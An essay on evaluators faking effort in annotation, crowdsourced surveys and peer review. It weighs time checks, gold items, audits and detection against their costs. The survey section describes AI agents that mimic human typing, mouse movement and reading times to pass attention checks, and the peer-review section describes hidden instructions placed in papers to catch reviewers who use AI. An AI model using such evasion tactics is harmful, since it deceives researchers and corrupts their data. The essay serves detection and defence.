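A check can lose its value even if the share of careful evaluators stays the same. Suppose that 90 per cent of evaluators are careful, and that 95 per cent of the careful ones but only 20 per cent of the careless ones pass a time check. Out of 1,000 evaluators, 855 careful and 20 careless ones pass, so an evaluator who passes has a 0.98 probability of being careful. If the careless evaluators learn to wait long enough that 95 per cent of them also pass, that probability falls to 0.90, the same as with no check.

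The check also becomes unfair to careful evaluators. They make up 45 of the 125 people who fail at first, and 45 of the 50 who fail after the careless evaluators adapt. The overall pass rate rises from 87.5 to 95 per cent, which the project's managers could easily mistake for an improvement in the workforce.

Some workers wait out minimum task times. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept about 150 responses. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5 per cent said they filled the extra time with other work. On Reddit, one worker described making lunch and checking messages before submitting a survey with a warning that "speeders" would be rejected.

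These workers weren't necessarily careless. A careful worker who finishes early has the same reason to wait, and 22.4 per cent of respondents reported having work unfairly rejected for being too fast. The figures are self-reports from people who happened to see the survey on one platform, so the shares may be quite different among professional annotators. But they are good evidence that recorded times can depend on the rules as well as on how long the work took.

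Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the time is humanly impossible. That seems right for rejections, though an unusually fast time can still justify sending someone more gold items.

### AI use by annotators

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts. They used typing records and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers used a language model. The study took place soon after chatbots became popular, and summarising is a task particularly well suited to chatbots.

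*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific said they used AI to answer open-ended questions. This doesn't show how often they used it, or whether they would use it for a task that takes one click.

Software can also do the whole task. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes online surveys as a fictional person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. A typical survey cost about 5 cents to complete, so one that paid $1.50 would be very profitable. The agent can also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including mistakes. Westwood generated the test answers without these imitations to save time, so the pass rate shows that the agent's answers looked human but not whether its behaviour would have.

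In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 checks of answers and behaviour on AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five that best separated the two groups. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working alone failed at least one. Agents that independent experts had designed without seeing the survey also failed every time. The best single check was for unusual typing patterns, such as a very fast or uniform pace.

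One expert, who had full knowledge of the checks and could practise on them, built an agent that passed all four of the checs the expert tried to beat. However, the agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and it lost money because it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That loss protects a cheap survey much better than an expert review that pays $100, and it protects neither from someone who wants to influence the results rather than earn money.

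Estimates of how common such agents are vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' survey on seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five checks ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes lower estimates from a study funded by Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

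Prolific has a financial interest in reassuring its customers, and Westwood objected that outside researchers could not test its detection tool. But the higher estimates may include people who pasted text or looked up answers. Prolific's researchers found that the flagged responses were poor, whereas AI chatbots did better than people on nearly all their measures, so they concluded that the responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

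Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate conflates three things: people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and agents that hold platform accounts without human involvement. Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey. To work on a well-run platform, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to pass device checks. Two of the five researchers have ties to Prolific, but the distinction is useful. A company that knows its annotators has more reason to worry that they will secretly ask a chatbot for the answer than to worry about independent agents.

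Account histories aren't a complete defence either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. A buyer could get a good record without having done the work behind it.

### AI-written peer reviews

Reviewers at machine learning conferences are technically skilled and often short of time, so it isn't surprising that many use AI. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations. It classified almost none of the ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 as AI-generated, but 7 per cent of those from 2024 and 20 per cent from 2025. At *Nature Communications*, the share reached 12 per cent in 2025.

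The imitations all came from one AI model, so the detector may work less well on text from others. But a commercial detector gave a similar figure. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 21 per cent of reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated and more than half showed some use of AI. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but its tool classified none of the 2022 reviews as entirely AI-generated.

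AI-generated reviews also tended to be longer. In the NeurIPS trial, people could raise a review's ratings by adding filler, and AI has made adding filler almost effortless. Emi argues that a long review, once a sign of careful thought, can now often indicate a lack of it.

Papers also received higher scores in reviews with more AI text, which Emi takes as evidence that reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but generous reviewers may also be more likely to use AI. In the ICML trial, allowing limited AI use hardly changed papers' scores.

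To catch reviewers who broke its ban, ICML also hid instructions in each paper that would leave a trace in text an AI model wrote about it, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The check identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result, which also punished any co-authors who had followed the rules.

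This check was designed to avoid false accusations, and a person inspected every flagged review. Kim and colleagues put the chance of any false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. But the check flagged only about 1.5 per cent of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5 per cent of the reviewers surveyed admitted using AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who used AI only to polish a paragraph would probably not be flagged. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check was easy to avoid and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

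The ban changed behaviour. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram's detector classified 48 per cent of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35 per cent when the conference allowed limited AI use. But the burden fell on reviewers who obeyed. Most of those who didn't use AI gave compliance with the rules as a reason, and some survey respondents complained that unenforceable bans mainly punish honest people.

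### Faking and permitted help

An evaluator fakes effort by presenting a judgment as their own careful work when it isn't. Using AI with permission is different. A reviewer might ask a model to explain an unfamiliar method, check the explanation against the paper and reach a better judgment in less time. Measuring effort by time would penalise this reviewer, and measuring it by the length of the review might reward someone who pasted one in without reading it.

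The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable AI use is hard to draw in practice. At ICML, 36.5 per cent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI in at least one way the policy prohibited, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many reviewers said they were unsure what was acceptable. Among those who used AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output very or extremely carefully, but the survey could not verify this.

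A review that took no human effort may be better than one that did. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But they also cite a comparison at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. If AI reviews are good enough, a journal can generate them itself, so it has no reason to pay a person to do it secretly.

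The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, argues that conferences should either automate reviewing or, if they want human judgment, penalise fully AI-generated reviews. If they do neither, AI reviews will crowd out human ones because they take less work to produce. Imas calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which different types of people send the same signal, so nobody can tell them apart.

Even openly permitted help can make human judgments less useful as an independent check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective labelling tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. AI models scored much higher when evaluated against the assisted labels than against labels from people working alone. For some labels, the F1 score, which combines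 precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher.

Suppose three evaluators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three instead copy a model that is right 85 per cent of the time, each person's labels improve, but the majority vote falls to 85 per cent. The evaluators also agree perfectly, so measuring quality by agreement would make the labels look much more reliable.

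A project that allows AI help should therefore specify what it needs from people. If the goal is the most accurate answer, the project can allow any tool and test the results. If the goal is an independent opinion, it could ask people to record a judgment before they consult a model, although it would be hard to tell whether they had complied.

### Defences and their costs

Keeping the checks secret is one of the easier defences. In the survey experiment, agents that didn't know about the checks always failed, and one that knew about them passed. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the checks so that people can't prepare for them. But details of the checks can leak, as ICML found, and workers can't easily contest a decision based on a rule they have never seen. A reasonable compromise is to tell evaluators what data the project collects and how to appeal, without revealing the exact thresholds.

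Even accurate checks will flag some honest people. If 5 per cent of evaluators were AI agents that always failed, and 2.4 per cent of real people failed by accident, about 31 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. Testing the checks on verified people first is essential. Zhang and colleagues discarded several checks that more than 16 per cent of their in-person participants had failed.

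Detailed monitoring can also invade evaluators' privacy. Typing records can capture text an evaluator deleted, and identity checks may put people off sensitive work. Westwood points out that an identity check can confirm who starts a task but not who finishes it, and that software that locks the screen is impractical on the phones many people use. Intrusive questions can also make data worse. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 79.6 per cent of workers said they would answer untruthfully if they thought a question violated their privacy.

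Questions about the specific item are less intrusive. For example, an evaluator who has just chosen between two answers could be asked which claim in the rejected one was wrong. Someone who guessed would find this much harder to answer than someone who read both. If the question takes 20 seconds and appears on 5 per cent of items, it adds an average of only one second per item. However, such questions offer little protection against AI, because a model with access to the item can answer them too. Westwood's agent correctly answered comprehension questions about short texts. Westwood also warns that harder questions could exclude honest people with less education or weaker English.

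Gold items that look ordinary hold up better because the easiest way to pass them is usually to judge every item properly. They need to be as hard as the real work, since AI agents pass simple attention checks almost every time. If a tenth of the items are gold, each useful label costs about 11 per cent more, plus the cost of finding reliable answers. The project also has to replace gold items regularly, in case workers share them. Gold items test accuracy but can't show that a person did the work, because an evaluator who uses a strong AI model may get them all right.

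Random audits don't rely on test items that evaluators might recognise, because an expert chooses which judgments to check after the evaluator has made them. Suppose careful evaluators are right 90 per cent of the time, careless ones guess between two answers, and an expert rechecks 20 judgments from each person. Flagging anyone with six or more errors would catch 98 per cent of the careless evaluators and about 1 per cent of the careful ones. At a minute per judgment, the audit would take 20 minutes of expert time per evaluator. Auditing long peer reviews would take far longer because, as Imas notes, judging whether a review is good can take as much work as reviewing the paper.

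Paying evaluators for accuracy removes the reason to fake effort, because they no longer earn anything by taking longer or writing more. But the bonus has to be large enough to justify the extra effort, and workers have to believe they will receive it. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 73 per cent of workers said bonuses made them try harder, but some doubted that the people offering them would pay.

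The consequences of a failed check matter as much as the check itself. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection lowers a worker's approval rate, and many tasks require a rate of 98 or 99 per cent. A time filter that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of a careful worker's tasks would shut them out of those jobs. ICLR is more cautious with suspected AI reviews, using detection tools only to decide which ones its senior reviewers should examine. Reviewers can then lose their own submissions over false claims or invented references, whether or not they used AI. This protects honest reviewers from the detector's mistakes, but it adds work for senior reviewers, who already oversee many other reviews.
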